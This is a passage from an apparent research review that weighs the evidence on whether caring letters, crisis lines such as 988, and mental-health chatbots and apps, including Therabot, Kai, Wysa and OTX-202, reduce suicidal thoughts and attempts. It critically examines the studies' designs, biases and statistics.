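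A letter might instead work as a reminder that help exists. If so, the sender shouldn't matter, and an automated message should work as well as a personal one. The VA results fit this account reasonably well, since changing who signed the cards made no difference and recipients apparently used more health care. But recipients did not make fewer suicide attempts. Motto's results fit less well, because his staff deliberately avoided telling people to seek treatment.

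Letters may also protect people by offering a route back to care. Some of Motto's patients, embarrassed at having refused treatment, asked the letter writer to help them find it when a new crisis came. Florida Tech's *390 Military & Caring Texts* describes how clinicians in Comtois's trial answered distressed replies with concern and a referral, and phoned immediately if there was a risk of suicide. If letters protect people this way, a computer can send the first message, but the reply has to reach a person or service that can act on it. An automated text from an unmonitored number would lose this benefit, and could do harm if someone in danger wrote back and nobody answered.

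Evidence is mixed on whether brief contacts lead people to get care. HCPLive reports a meta-analysis in which people who got brief help in acute care had three times the odds of being linked to follow-up care (odds ratio 3.04, confidence interval 1.79 to 5.17). Most of the programmes combined several kinds of help, including care coordination by staff. Homan and colleagues found no clear increase (odds ratio 2.25, confidence interval 0.71 to 7.17), and correcting for missing trials lowered the estimate to 1.09.

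Carter and colleagues doubt that greater use of care explains their results, because the postcard group had fewer psychiatric admissions than the control group over five years (447 versus 710). This is only weak evidence against that explanation. More outpatient care could have reduced admissions by preventing crises, and the researchers did not measure outpatient care.

Hospital records are a misleading measure of success if contacts make people more willing to seek help. Kapur's team suggested that this might explain the extra self-harm in their pilot, because people who got the letters and calls may have been more willing to come to hospital after an episode. The contacts may also have done harm, and hospital visits alone cannot show which explanation is right.

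Milner and colleagues identify another explanation, that people learn other ways of dealing with a crisis. This would help explain why the difference in Carter's trial lasted for four years after the last postcard. A feeling of being remembered might be expected to fade, as the difference in Motto's trial did. *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention* describes a planned trial that should give more direct evidence. It will randomise 510 veterans and service members and use repeated phone surveys to see whether caring texts change how connected, trapped or important to others people feel.

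### From scheduled messages to chatbots

Software already sends some caring contacts. Under the protocol for a trial with urban American Indian youth, a platform sends 28 to 30 preprogrammed texts over a year, including messages for birthdays and the anniversary of a loss, and staff can type individual replies (*Caring Text Messages for Suicide Prevention in Urban American Indian Youth*). In New Zealand, Ng, Diamond and colleagues found that texts were acceptable to people who had attempted suicide, and recommended research on automated delivery (*Caring contact SMS text messages following suicidal behaviour*). People wrote the messages in both cases, so even a good result would not show what happens when a model composes them.

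Caring letters arrive whether or not the person has asked for help, and they keep coming even if the person ignores them. A chatbot normally does nothing until someone types, so it is a poor fit for people who have stopped reaching out because they feel like a burden. A company could program its chatbot to write first in the weeks after a crisis, which would be much closer to what Motto tested. But the company would need the person's consent, and a message about a past crisis could reveal it to someone else who saw their phone.

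The timing also differs. Letters are sent a month or more apart, so few will arrive during the hours when suicidal intent peaks. If letters prevent deaths, they probably do so by changing how people feel between crises, or whom they turn to when the next one begins. Someone who opens a chatbot at the peak of a crisis needs help within the hour, so the closest human comparison is a call to a crisis line.

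## Outcome studies of crisis lines

Most outcome studies of crisis lines measure how callers feel during the call or in the weeks after it. Very few look at whether callers later attempt suicide or die by it. Demand for the service keeps growing. In March 2026, the US 988 Lifeline received 15% more calls, texts and chats than a year earlier and nearly 50% more than two years earlier, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026).

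The Lifeline is a network of more than 200 local crisis centres. Before July 2022 it was called the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline and had a ten-digit number. Madelyn Gould of Columbia University has led much of the research on it.

### What a responder does

A responder starts by listening, taking the caller seriously and making it easier for them to talk. The responder then asks directly whether the caller is thinking about suicide and, if so, how likely they are to act and how soon. Together they work out how the caller can stay safe for the next few hours and what to do if the thoughts return. The responder may also refer the caller to a mental health service and arrange to ring back.

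*National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 437 suicidal callers, held on average 13 days after their calls. Of these callers, 73% remembered making a plan to stay safe after the call, 67% remembered a plan for any future crisis, and 49% remembered a referral to mental health services.

Lifeline responders judge a caller's danger using a model based on the interpersonal theory of suicide. They look for suicidal desire, intent and capability, and for protective factors such as connection to others. They consider a caller at "imminent risk" if they believe the caller would be likely to seriously harm or kill themselves without urgent action. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, knew of no study that had tested how well the parts of this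 model identify such callers.

Responders send emergency services as a last resort. The policy requires this if a caller at imminent risk cannot or will not do anything to stay safe, or has already begun an attempt. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) gives figures from centres that reported on such calls between late 2019 and late 2023. Drapeau works for Vibrant Emotional Health, which runs the Lifeline. The centres sent emergency services on 2.0% of nearly two million calls. The caller had agreed in 0.9% of all calls and had not agreed in 0.8%. In the other 0.3%, nobody could find the person, and the records don't show whether they had agreed.

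Crisis centres have varied widely in how often their calls lead to an emergency response. In 2007 data from four centres, between 0.5% and 8.5% of calls led to one. Some centres may have had more callers in acute danger, but the Lifeline concluded that centres also differed in how they defined and handled imminent risk. Many people overestimate how often calls lead to an emergency response, or fear one anyway. In a 2023 poll that Drapeau cites, 41% of US adults worried that contacting 988 would bring the police, which may keep some of them from calling.

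### Distress before and after a call

The simplest way to study a crisis line is to ask callers how they feel at the start and end of the call. Gould, Kalafat and colleagues did this with 1,085 suicidal callers to eight US centres (*An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2*, 2007). Callers became significantly less suicidal during the call. The researchers reached 380 of them (35%) again within three weeks. Their hopelessness and psychological pain had fallen further, but their intent to die had not, and 43% had had suicidal thoughts since the call. Callers who still intended to die at the end of the call were the most likely to be suicidal later.

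This study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the call. People tend to call when they feel close to their worst, so they will usually be nearer their normal level when next measured, with or without help (regression to the mean). Suicidal crises are especially prone to this because their most intense periods are short.

Suppose callers rate their intent to die at 8 out of 10, on average, when the call begins. Suppose also that, without the call, half would have dropped to 4 over the same period and half would have stayed at 8, for an average of 6. The table shows what a before-and-after study would report if the call helped, did nothing or did harm.

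| | Start of call | End, without the call | End, with the call | Fall the study reports | True effect of the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The call helps | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 point better |
| The call does nothing | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 | None |
| The call does harm | 8 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 point worse |

The study would report an improvement in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers would need to know that callers would have averaged 6 without the call, and they cannot learn this by measuring only callers.

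The fall during the call is somewhat better evidence than the fall over three weeks, because a crisis has less time to pass by itself during one call. But callers give these ratings while talking to someone who is trying to help them, and some may say they feel better to be polite or to end the call.

Another weakness of the later results is that they leave out nearly two-thirds of the callers. About 164 of the 380 people the researchers reached had had suicidal thoughts again. If 20% of the 705 others had too, the figure for all callers would be 28%, and if 70% had, it would be 61%. People may be hard to reach because they have recovered and want to forget the call, or because they are in hospital, still in crisis or dead.

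### What callers and responders report

In the 2025 interviews, nearly 98% of callers said the call had helped them (72% "a lot" and 26% "a little"), and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves (70% "a lot" and 19% "a little"). Three people said the call had made things a little worse. But 41% had had suicidal thoughts since the call.

These callers were not a random sample. Responders asked 1,169 people at the end of their calls whether researchers could contact them, and 900 agreed. Responders did not ask anyone who needed emergency services, so the study left out many of the people in the most danger. They also could not ask anyone who had hung up in anger. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that responders may have been selective about whom they asked.

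The question about being stopped from suicide also requires callers to know what they would have done without the call, and some seem to have interpreted it more loosely. When asked how likely they had been to act on their suicidal thoughts, 111 callers said "not at all". But only 51 people in the whole study said that the call had not stopped them or that the question did not apply. Even allowing for a few who skipped the question, at least 57 of the 111 must have said that the call stopped them from killing themselves. Some may have been afraid of what they might do later that night, but others were probably just expressing gratitude.

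Callers who rated their responder highly for listening, solving problems together and attending to safety were less likely to have had suicidal thoughts since the call. Better calls may have longer-lasting effects, or people who have recovered may remember the call more fondly. Getting a referral had no detectable association with any of the outcomes, perhaps because many people never use the referral. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020), a review of 33 studies, describes one in which 42% of callers had followed up a referral about two weeks later. The figure was 77% for people already in treatment and 26% for those who were not.

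Responders' reports give a better view of callers in immediate danger. For the 2016 study, 132 responders at eight centres filled in a form after each of 491 calls from people they considered at imminent risk. In 76.4% of these calls, the caller agreed to at least one step to stay safe. Callers most often agreed to do something themselves to reduce the danger, such as working on a safety plan (44%), to accept a follow-up call (29%) or to involve another person (25%). In 13% of calls, the caller agreed to get rid of the means of suicide. Responders sent emergency services without the caller's agreement in 24.6% of calls, including some in which the caller had agreed to other steps.

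In 39% of the calls, responders judged that the risk had fallen enough that no emergency response was needed. Responders therefore often reached an agreement with people in serious danger, but we don't know whether callers kept to it, because the responders were assessing their own work and the researchers did not contact the callers.

### Listening in on calls

In silent monitoring, researchers listen to live calls and rate them without taking part, so the ratings don't depend on what either side remembers. The best-known such study, by Brian Mishara and colleagues in 2007, covered 1,431 calls to a US network that preceded the Lifeline. Hoffberg and colleagues report that callers improved on average, but many measures did not change significantly between the start and end of the call. Callers did better when responders were supportive and respectful and worked on the problem with them.

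Call quality was uneven. Responders did not ask about suicidal thoughts in 50.5% of calls. In 15.6%, they fell below the researchers' minimum standard, for example by showing no empathy or respect. In four calls, the responder told the caller to go ahead with suicide. Twice, the researchers had to start an emergency response for a caller at imminent risk because the responder had not.

An attempt was already under way in 33 of the calls. The researchers knew that emergency services were sent in only six of these, and in eight others the caller changed their mind. In the remaining 19, the researchers observed nothing that reduced the danger.

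Responders who don't ask callers about suicidal thoughts will miss some who have them. Kalafat, Gould and colleagues (2007), in *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1*, followed up 801 callers whom crisis centres had recorded as not suicidal. Nearly 12% reported having suicidal thoughts during the call or since. Some of those thoughts may have begun after the call, so the figure may overstate how many suicidal callers the responders missed.

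These findings led the Lifeline to write its policy on imminent risk, and practice seems to have improved since. In the 2012 data, responders reported sending emergency services in 77% of calls with an attempt in progress. When researchers monitored 241 calls to ten California centres in 2014, responders at Lifeline centres asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at centres outside the network.

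A later study by Mishara's team in Quebec found much less change than callers' own accounts would suggest. Monitors rated suicidal urgency on a seven-point scale, from thinking about suicide without a plan to having decided to act within 24 hours. Urgency stayed the same in 76% of calls, fell in 16% and rose in 8%. The scale measures plans and timing, so it could miss relief in someone whose plans had not changed. Urgency rose in 5% of calls taken by responders with at least 140 hours of practice, compared with 12% of calls taken by less experienced responders. Volunteers did as well as paid staff.

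### The ASIST trial

Researchers cannot ethically turn away suicidal callers at random, but they can randomise how responders are trained. Gould and colleagues did this in a trial published in 2013, which Hoffberg and colleagues consider the most robust evidence on what happens during a call. The trial used Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), which teaches people to explore a suicidal person's ambivalence and agree on a safety plan with them. Lifeline centres received the training in a randomised order, so that those still waiting could serve as a comparison.

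Monitors who listened to 1,507 calls found that callers were more likely to seem less suicidal by the end if the responder had ASIST training (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 2.18). They were also more likely to seem less depressed, less overwhelmed and more hopeful, with odds ratios between 1.31 and 1.46. Trained responders more often explored callers' reasons for living and their ambivalence about dying, but were no more likely to ask about plans, preparations, intent or earlier attempts.

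Regression to the mean cannot easily explain this result, because callers in both groups would have recovered at the same rate without help. The trial is good evidence that what a responder does affects how a caller feels by the end of the call. This matters for chatbots because it suggests that the content of a crisis conversation has an effect beyond that of time passing. But the trial compared one kind of call with another, so it cannot show how either compares with no call. It also did not follow callers after they hung up, so nobody knows whether the difference lasted.

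The review includes only one other randomised trial. It tested four programmes for relatives and friends who had called a line because they were worried about a suicidal man who would not seek help. The callers reported fewer suicide attempts by these men afterwards, but Hoffberg and colleagues doubt the findings because of heavy dropout, inconsistent participant numbers and errors in the published results.

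### Text and chat lines

Text and chat lines are the crisis lines most like chatbots, since the person types and cannot hear a voice. The evidence on them is newer and more limited than the evidence on phone calls. Hoffberg and colleagues searched for studies up to May 2018 and found three on chat and none on text messages. One of the three examined 526 chat logs from a Dutch service and found that 20% of users seemed to feel better by the end and 33% did not.

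Later American surveys are more favourable, including two of their own that Gould and colleagues summarise in the 2025 paper. In the first, two-thirds of suicidal people who used the Lifeline's chat service said it had helped, and nearly half said they were less suicidal by the end. In the second, nearly 90% of people who texted Crisis Text Line, a separate US service, found the conversation helpful, and nearly half of the suicidal texters felt less suicidal. The two helpfulness figures are not directly comparable, because the second includes people who were not suicidal. Both surveys were automated, and people who abandon a conversation halfway are unlikely to complete them.

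Chat may have received lower ratings than the phone for reasons other than how well it works. The phone figure, 98% of callers saying they had been helped, comes from interviews with people who had agreed to take part, and typing a low score into an anonymous form is easier than giving one to an interviewer. People who choose chat may also differ from people who choose to call.

*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg et al., 2026) describes several Canadian studies of text-based services. In 112 text exchanges about suicide, users' distress fell, and longer exchanges were associated with fuller discussion of the problem and more planning. The longer exchanges may have helped more, or people who were already benefiting may have stayed longer. On a related online platform, many people left when a form asked for personal information. A service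 that needs to follow up with people or send them help has to ask for some of this information, and may lose users by doing so.

### Suicide deaths

Death records avoid the problem of missing callers because researchers can look up everyone. A study in Hong Kong matched older users of a telephone helpline with coroners' records. The suicide rate among users was 2.6 times that of older people in general, for both men and women. Hoffberg and colleagues rate it as the only one of their 33 studies with a low risk of bias, but caution that it does not show that the line failed. People use a helpline because they are in trouble, so even without it their risk would have been higher than that of older people in general. The study did not compare users with equally troubled people who did not call.

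The launch of 988 in July 2022 also let researchers see whether suicide fell across a whole population once a crisis line became easier to reach. An April 2026 research letter in JAMA by Vishal Patel and colleagues compared actual suicides with a projection from earlier trends. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports that there were 35,529 suicides among people aged 15 to 34 between July 2022 and December 2024, 11.0% fewer than the 39,901 expected (confidence interval 8.7% to 13.1%).

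As a check, the researchers looked at people over 65, who use the line less, and found that suicides fell less among them (4.5% below projection). They found no similar fall among young people in England, which had no comparable change to its crisis line. Leaving the pandemic years out of the projection made little difference. In the ten US states where answered calls grew most, suicides among the young were 18.2% below projection, compared with 10.6% in the ten states where calls grew least.

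That last comparison is less favourable to 988 than it looks. Answered calls rose by 146% in the first group of states and by 24% in the second, yet the reduction in suicides in the second group was more than half as large as in the first. If the reduction rose linearly with the growth in calls, a state with no growth would have had about 9% fewer suicides than projected. This is a rough calculation from two points, but it suggests that most of the national difference had little to do with the number of extra calls. Publicity about 988 might have helped people who never rang it. The projection might also have been too high, since it assumed that a long rise in youth suicide would continue.

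There are two other reasons for caution. Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026) reports that the effect looked slight when the researchers first examined all ages together, and that the large fall appeared when they separated the age groups. Young people do use 988 more, which is a good reason to look at them separately, but searching through subgroups makes a chance finding more likely. The fall may also have other causes. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer of Syracuse University, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American, in *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, that states with more 988 use may also be investing more in suicide prevention generally. The Miami Herald's *Youth Suicides Declined After Creation of National Hotline* reports that others pointed to the end of the pandemic and to new prevention programmes in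 schools.

A second study, *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* (Hansen, Kannan and Zhang, 2026), reached the opposite conclusion. Some states had been sending many more of their calls to centres elsewhere than others had, and these states improved the most at answering calls locally when 988 brought new money. If answering more calls locally saves lives, suicides should have fallen further there than in other states. The study found no detectable difference, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out even a modest short-term reduction.

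This design is better at excluding other explanations, such as the end of the pandemic, which affected every state. But it can only detect benefits that were larger in some states than in others, so it would miss any benefit that the shorter number brought equally to all of them. Many of the calls that a state did not answer went to national backup centres, so some callers would have spoken to a responder even without extra local capacity. The finding is therefore evidence against the claim that this extra capacity prevented many deaths, but it does not show whether crisis lines prevent any.

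US suicides at all ages peaked in 2022, fell until 2024 and then rose by nearly 250 in 2025, according to provisional figures in KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026). Contacts with 988 kept growing during this time. Many other things affect the national total, so neither the fall nor the rise is much evidence of 988's effect.

### Crisis lines as a benchmark

Hoffberg and colleagues concluded that "high quality evidence demonstrating crisis line effectiveness is lacking". They rated 80% of the studies they reviewed as at high risk of bias, often because the studies left out the callers at greatest risk or had no adequate comparison. They still supported keeping and expanding crisis lines because the available evidence pointed towards benefit.

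Later reviews differ mainly in tone. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* states that "some evidence" indicates that crisis lines prevent suicide. Adam Bryant Miller, who co-wrote a JAMA paper on crisis lines, is more doubtful, saying in RTI International's *JAMA paper says more research is needed to optimize crisis hotlines* that researchers "really do not understand how and to what extent" the lines prevent suicide deaths. Spahn and colleagues found that phone and text services consistently reduced distress and suicidal thoughts, mostly in the short term. However, they did not formally assess the quality of the studies, and before-and-after studies can produce consistent results because they share the same flaw.

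Crisis lines are nevertheless the usual benchmark for chatbots. The improvement in how callers feel could be partly due to regression to the mean, and matching it would not be evidence that a chatbot prevents deaths. Although crisis lines have not been proven to prevent deaths either, they are not equivalent to chatbots, because they can send an ambulance and a randomised trial supports the training of their responders.

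The comparison also depends on which responders a chatbot is measured against. The responders Mishara's team monitored in 2003 and 2004 asked about suicide only half the time, so a chatbot that asked every distressed user would do better in that respect. It might still do worse than an experienced responder at a good centre today. And some of its users would never have called a crisis line. In Ueda-Ballmer's survey of US adults under 50, far more named generative AI than 988 as somewhere they might look for mental health support.

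## Controlled trials of chatbots and other automated support

As of December 2026, no published randomised trial appears to have tested whether a generative chatbot (one that composes its own replies) reduces suicidal ideation or attempts among people in an acute suicidal crisis. Researchers have tested generative chatbots with people at lower risk, and more scripted software with suicidal patients.

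Elbarbary and colleagues included 11 studies in their review of AI chatbots and suicide. Only one, a pilot that predates ChatGPT, was a randomised trial with results. It tested Jaspr Health, a system built for suicidal patients in emergency departments. Patients who used Jaspr received significantly more evidence-based care, and Elbarbary and colleagues rated the pilot's methods the best of the 11 studies. But the pilot measured only the care patients received and the immediate effects, so it cannot show whether Jaspr reduced later suicide attempts. The patients were also already in hospital, with staff nearby.

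*Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot for people with suicidal ideation, built by giving GPT-4 instructions based on established crisis intervention methods. It scored highly on ease of use, emotional support and four other measures, and Elbarbary and colleagues count these scores as evidence of effectiveness. But without a randomised comparison, they cannot show that the chatbot makes a suicide attempt less likely. Research on general-purpose chatbots is even further from a trial. According to the 2026 review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, most of it examines replies to single messages written by researchers.

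The table lists four larger or more recent trials. Therabot and Kai are generative, while Wysa and OTX-202 rely mainly on prepared content.

| System | Participants | Comparison | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 US adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder | Waiting list | Symptoms of those conditions |
| Kai | 995 distressed university students in Israel | Group therapy, or a waiting list | Anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress, well-being and life satisfaction |
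| Wysa | 76 patients waiting for NHS talking therapy in London | Usual care without the app | Depression |
| OTX-202 | 339 US psychiatric inpatients admitted for suicidal thoughts or an attempt | A similar-looking app | Time to first suicide attempt |

### Therabot

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the first clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot, Therabot. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of the 210 participants to use it for eight weeks and prompted them to do so during the first four. Almost three-quarters of this group were having no other treatment. On average, their depression symptoms fell by 51%, their anxiety symptoms by 31%, and their concerns about weight and body image by 19%.

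Those percentages include any recovery that would have happened anyway, so the comparison with the waiting list is better evidence. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* that symptoms fell significantly more with Therabot than without it at both four and eight weeks.

The trial provides less evidence about suicide, but it does show how much human help the chatbot needed. Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that when the software detected a possible crisis, Therabot kept talking to the user, a flashing button offered a direct connection to 911, 988 or Crisis Text Line, and a staff member called or texted. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and contacted participants 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

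About 100 people used Therabot and sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in all. Staff intervened 28 times, which is about once for every 900 messages and once for every four users. A developer who checked a few hundred messages before launch could easily find nothing wrong. Some of the 15 safety interventions may not have involved a crisis, because the software sometimes flagged people who were talking about death with no intention of acting. The count also excludes any danger that both the software and the staff missed.

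Therabot does not end a conversation even if the user refuses other help and ignores calls from staff. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, told Hepburn that ending it could have serious consequences. That is plausible, and Kaveladze and colleagues make a similar case, but the trial did not compare continuing such conversations with ending them. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, told Dartmouth that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

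### Kai

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, April 2026) reports the largest of the four trials. After 12 weeks, anxiety among students who used the AI agent Kai had improved by about two points more on a 21-point scale than among those in group therapy (2.17, 95% confidence interval 1.67 to 2.67) or on the waiting list (2.15, 1.65 to 2.65). Their depression had also improved by two points more than that of students on the waiting list. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

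A companion paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), gives the averages behind these differences for 977 students, apparently from the same trial. The average anxiety score fell from 7.2 to 6.3 with Kai and rose from 7.5 to 8.7 in both other groups. More than half of Kai's advantage therefore came from the other students getting worse. Keeping students from getting worse during a stressful period is a real benefit. But Kai's advantage over the group therapy, which a psychologist led for about 20 people at a time, is less impressive because that therapy did no more for anxiety than the waiting list.

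Students could not take part if they were acutely suicidal or psychotic, in psychotherapy, or taking psychiatric medication. The average participant had only mild symptoms. Licensed clinicians reviewed flagged conversations in real time and could contact the student. According to a university press release on EurekAlert! (2026), a human support team was also available at all hours.

There are other reasons for caution. HCPLive's *Conversational AI Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes* identifies Anat Shoshani, who led the trial, as chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that students rated their own symptoms and that about 35% of each group had dropped out by the three-month follow-up.

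The loneliest students used Kai for about 124 minutes a week, compared with 61 minutes for the least lonely, and it reduced their anxiety more (by 2.9 points, compared with 1.1). This is relevant to the idea that a chatbot can reach people who confide in nobody. The trial did not measure contact with other people as an outcome, so it cannot show whether Kai encouraged or replaced such contact.

### Wysa

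Wysa restricts its chatbot to replies that clinicians have approved in advance. Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues planned to test it on 480 NHS patients but recruited only 76 (*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, 2026). They had follow-up data for 46, of whom 30 had been given the chatbot. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Wysa.

Depression scores fell by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. After adjustment for starting scores, patients with Wysa did 0.28 points worse, but the confidence interval ran from 2.82 points better to 3.37 points worse. The researchers considered a two-point difference clinically meaningful, so the trial could not rule out a useful benefit or an equally large harm. Twelve of the 30 patients never used the app. Both groups had about six therapy sessions during the trial, which may have limited how much Wysa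 could add.

The trial excluded anyone with suicidal ideation or a score above 15 for depression or anxiety. Even so, four of the 18 people who used Wysa triggered its function for getting urgent help, and the software flagged suicidal language from one user. Staff reviewed these alerts. People who pass screening at the start of a trial can still need help later.

### Better than what?

A waiting list is an easy comparison for a chatbot to beat, because only the people who get the chatbot expect to feel better and have somewhere to put their worries into words. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) grouped trials in university students by what the chatbot was compared with. In three comparisons with no treatment or something minimal, students who used a chatbot were less depressed by about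 four-tenths of a standard deviation (−0.41, confidence interval −0.56 to −0.27).

Two other trials compared a chatbot called MYLO with ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly turns what the user types into a question. The estimate slightly favoured ELIZA (0.17, confidence interval −0.58 to 0.91), but the interval is wide enough that MYLO could be much better or much worse than ELIZA. If ELIZA can do about as well without understanding the user, some of the benefit in waiting-list trials may come from writing about a problem, whatever the reply.

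A waiting list can be a reasonable comparison, since some users would otherwise have no support. But people on a trial's waiting list know that help is coming and may put off looking for it elsewhere, so they represent even those users imperfectly.

Trials seldom include the chatbots most people use. But in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. This design can separate the benefit of therapeutic content from that of having any chatbot to talk to. However, the trial was about depression, anxiety and well-being, not suicidal crises.

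### From trial participants to people in crisis

Someone who opens ChatGPT during a suicidal crisis is in a very different position from most people in these trials. The Kai and Wysa trials excluded suicidal applicants for good reason, since a waiting list could be dangerous for them. But a reply that soothes a mildly anxious student may feel dismissive to a person who wants to die. One Wysa user told interviewers that its messages could seem sarcastic or critical "when you're in that very vulnerable state".

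Excluding people at high risk also leaves almost no attempts to count. If 1% of students attempt suicide in a year, a group of 329, the size of the Kai group in the companion paper, would average fewer than one attempt in 12 weeks. With so few attempts, a trial of that size could not show whether a chatbot had halved the rate or doubled it.

Depression scores are a poor substitute for a direct measure of suicidal thoughts. The Kai and Wysa trials both used the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire in which only one item is about thoughts of death or self-harm. A person's total score can improve because they are sleeping and eating better, even if their answer to that item stays the same.

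Human monitoring also makes the results harder to interpret. If a Therabot user became suicidal, got a call from staff and recovered, nobody could tell whether the chatbot or the call had helped. The trials of Therabot and Kai therefore tested a chatbot combined with staff monitoring, which would be very hard to provide for a service as large as ChatGPT. At Therabot's rate, staff would have to intervene over safety about 140,000 times for every million similar users in the length of one trial. The rate for a general-purpose chatbot could be much lower, because most of its users do not have a diagnosed disorder. Researchers have begun to study how such oversight could work in practice, but *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, one such study, did not randomise users either.

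Trials that exclude people in crisis cannot show whether chatbots help or harm them.

### An app for suicidal inpatients

Researchers can run controlled trials with people at high risk. Bryan, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *A Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Inpatients With Elevated Suicide Risk*, did so at six US psychiatric units. They tested OTX-202, a phone app with 12 short modules based on cognitive behavioural therapy for suicidal people. A chatbot guides the user through fixed lessons, videos and exercises, without the open-ended conversation that ChatGPT offers. At least one of the researchers works for Oui Therapeutics, which developed the app.

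The control group's app was a much fairer comparison than a waiting list. It looked similar and included safety planning and information about mental health, but did not teach the therapy's skills for managing emotions and questioning thoughts. Neither the patients nor the people who assessed them were told which app each patient had. All patients also got usual care.

The main result was that, among the 266 patients with any follow-up data, more attempted suicide with OTX-202 (20 of 127, or 15.7%) than with the control app (11 of 139, or 7.9%). The hazard ratio was 2.01 (confidence interval 0.96 to 4.19), so the difference could be due to chance, but the interval is compatible with only a very small benefit. The trial stopped early because it was very unlikely to show a benefit on this outcome. More patients in the OTX-202 group had borderline personality disorder (25.6% against 15.2%),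 which is associated with suicidal behaviour, but adjusting for this and other differences barely changed the result.

A more favourable figure comes from patients who had attempted suicide before the trial. Bryan and colleagues report that OTX-202 reduced their rate of further attempts by 58.3% (rate ratio 0.42, confidence interval 0.18 to 0.95). They had planned to analyse these patients separately, but not with this method, which counts repeat attempts by the same person. The figure also includes interrupted attempts, which someone or something else stops, and aborted attempts, which people stop themselves. The table gives the numbers before adjustment.

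| Patients with earlier attempts | OTX-202 (84 people) | Control app (86 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual attempts | 16 | 17 |
| Interrupted attempts | 5 | 7 |
| Aborted attempts | 11 | 22 |
| All | 32 | 46 |

Nearly all of the difference is in aborted attempts, while actual attempts were about equally common in both groups. Fewer aborted attempts could still be a benefit if they mean that people came close to an attempt less often. The rate of all attempts was 58% lower with OTX-202 after statistical adjustment, but 26% lower before it.

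The published numbers are also inconsistent. The paper reports that 20 people in the OTX-202 group made at least one actual attempt, but it counts only 17 actual attempts in that group. The two figures cannot both be right if they cover the same people and period. Until the researchers explain the discrepancy, both the unfavourable main result and the favourable subgroup result are less certain than they appear.

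By week 24, suicidal ideation had fallen steeply in both groups, by 17.4 points with OTX-202 and 14.7 with the control app on a scale of 0 to 38. The difference between the groups was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Safety planning in the control app may have helped those patients too, which would make any benefit of OTX-202 harder to detect.

### Can suicide-specific content work without a therapist?

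Supporters of automated help can argue that therapy aimed directly at suicidal thoughts is effective, and that software can deliver much of it. Bryan and colleagues cite trials in which therapists using this approach reduced attempts by 40% to 60% among people who had made one before. Few clinicians offer this therapy, but an app can teach people at any hour, and in the same way every time, to recognise their warning signs and plan for a crisis. The subgroup result for OTX-202 is consistent with what therapists achieved.

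A later study gives this argument a little more support. Bryan's *OTX-202 Smartphone App to Reduce Suicidal Ideation Among High-Risk Transition-Age Youth* reports on 59 people aged 18 to 25 who had recently attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts with intent to die. Over 12 weeks, their suicidal ideation fell by 5.1 points, a large drop, and three reported an attempt. There was no control group, and people who join a study soon after a crisis would be expected to improve anyway. The paper's introduction also gives the inpatient trial's favourable results but omits its main result.

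These 59 people also had professional support. The US Food and Drug Administration required them to be in mental health treatment throughout, and they met a researcher every week. They completed an average of 9.0 of the 12 modules, whereas the inpatients, who had nobody to encourage them after discharge, completed 4.4. Among inpatients who had attempted suicide before, the rate of further attempts was 14% lower for each module completed. The modules may have helped, or people who were already doing better may have found them easier to finish.

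The argument justifies another trial of OTX-202 in people who have attempted suicide before, with repeat attempts as the planned outcome. It does not show that automated content already prevents attempts, because the one randomised trial designed to test this found no benefit on its main measure. Even a clear success in a new trial would be weak evidence about ChatGPT, which writes something different for each user, while everyone using OTX-202 works through the same 12 modules.

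## What people who turned to chatbots in a crisis report

Most chatbot trials exclude people in a suicidal crisis, so researchers have relied on what such people say about their own experience. In the best-known result, 3% of a group of people who used Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend, credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts.

### Where the 3% figure comes from

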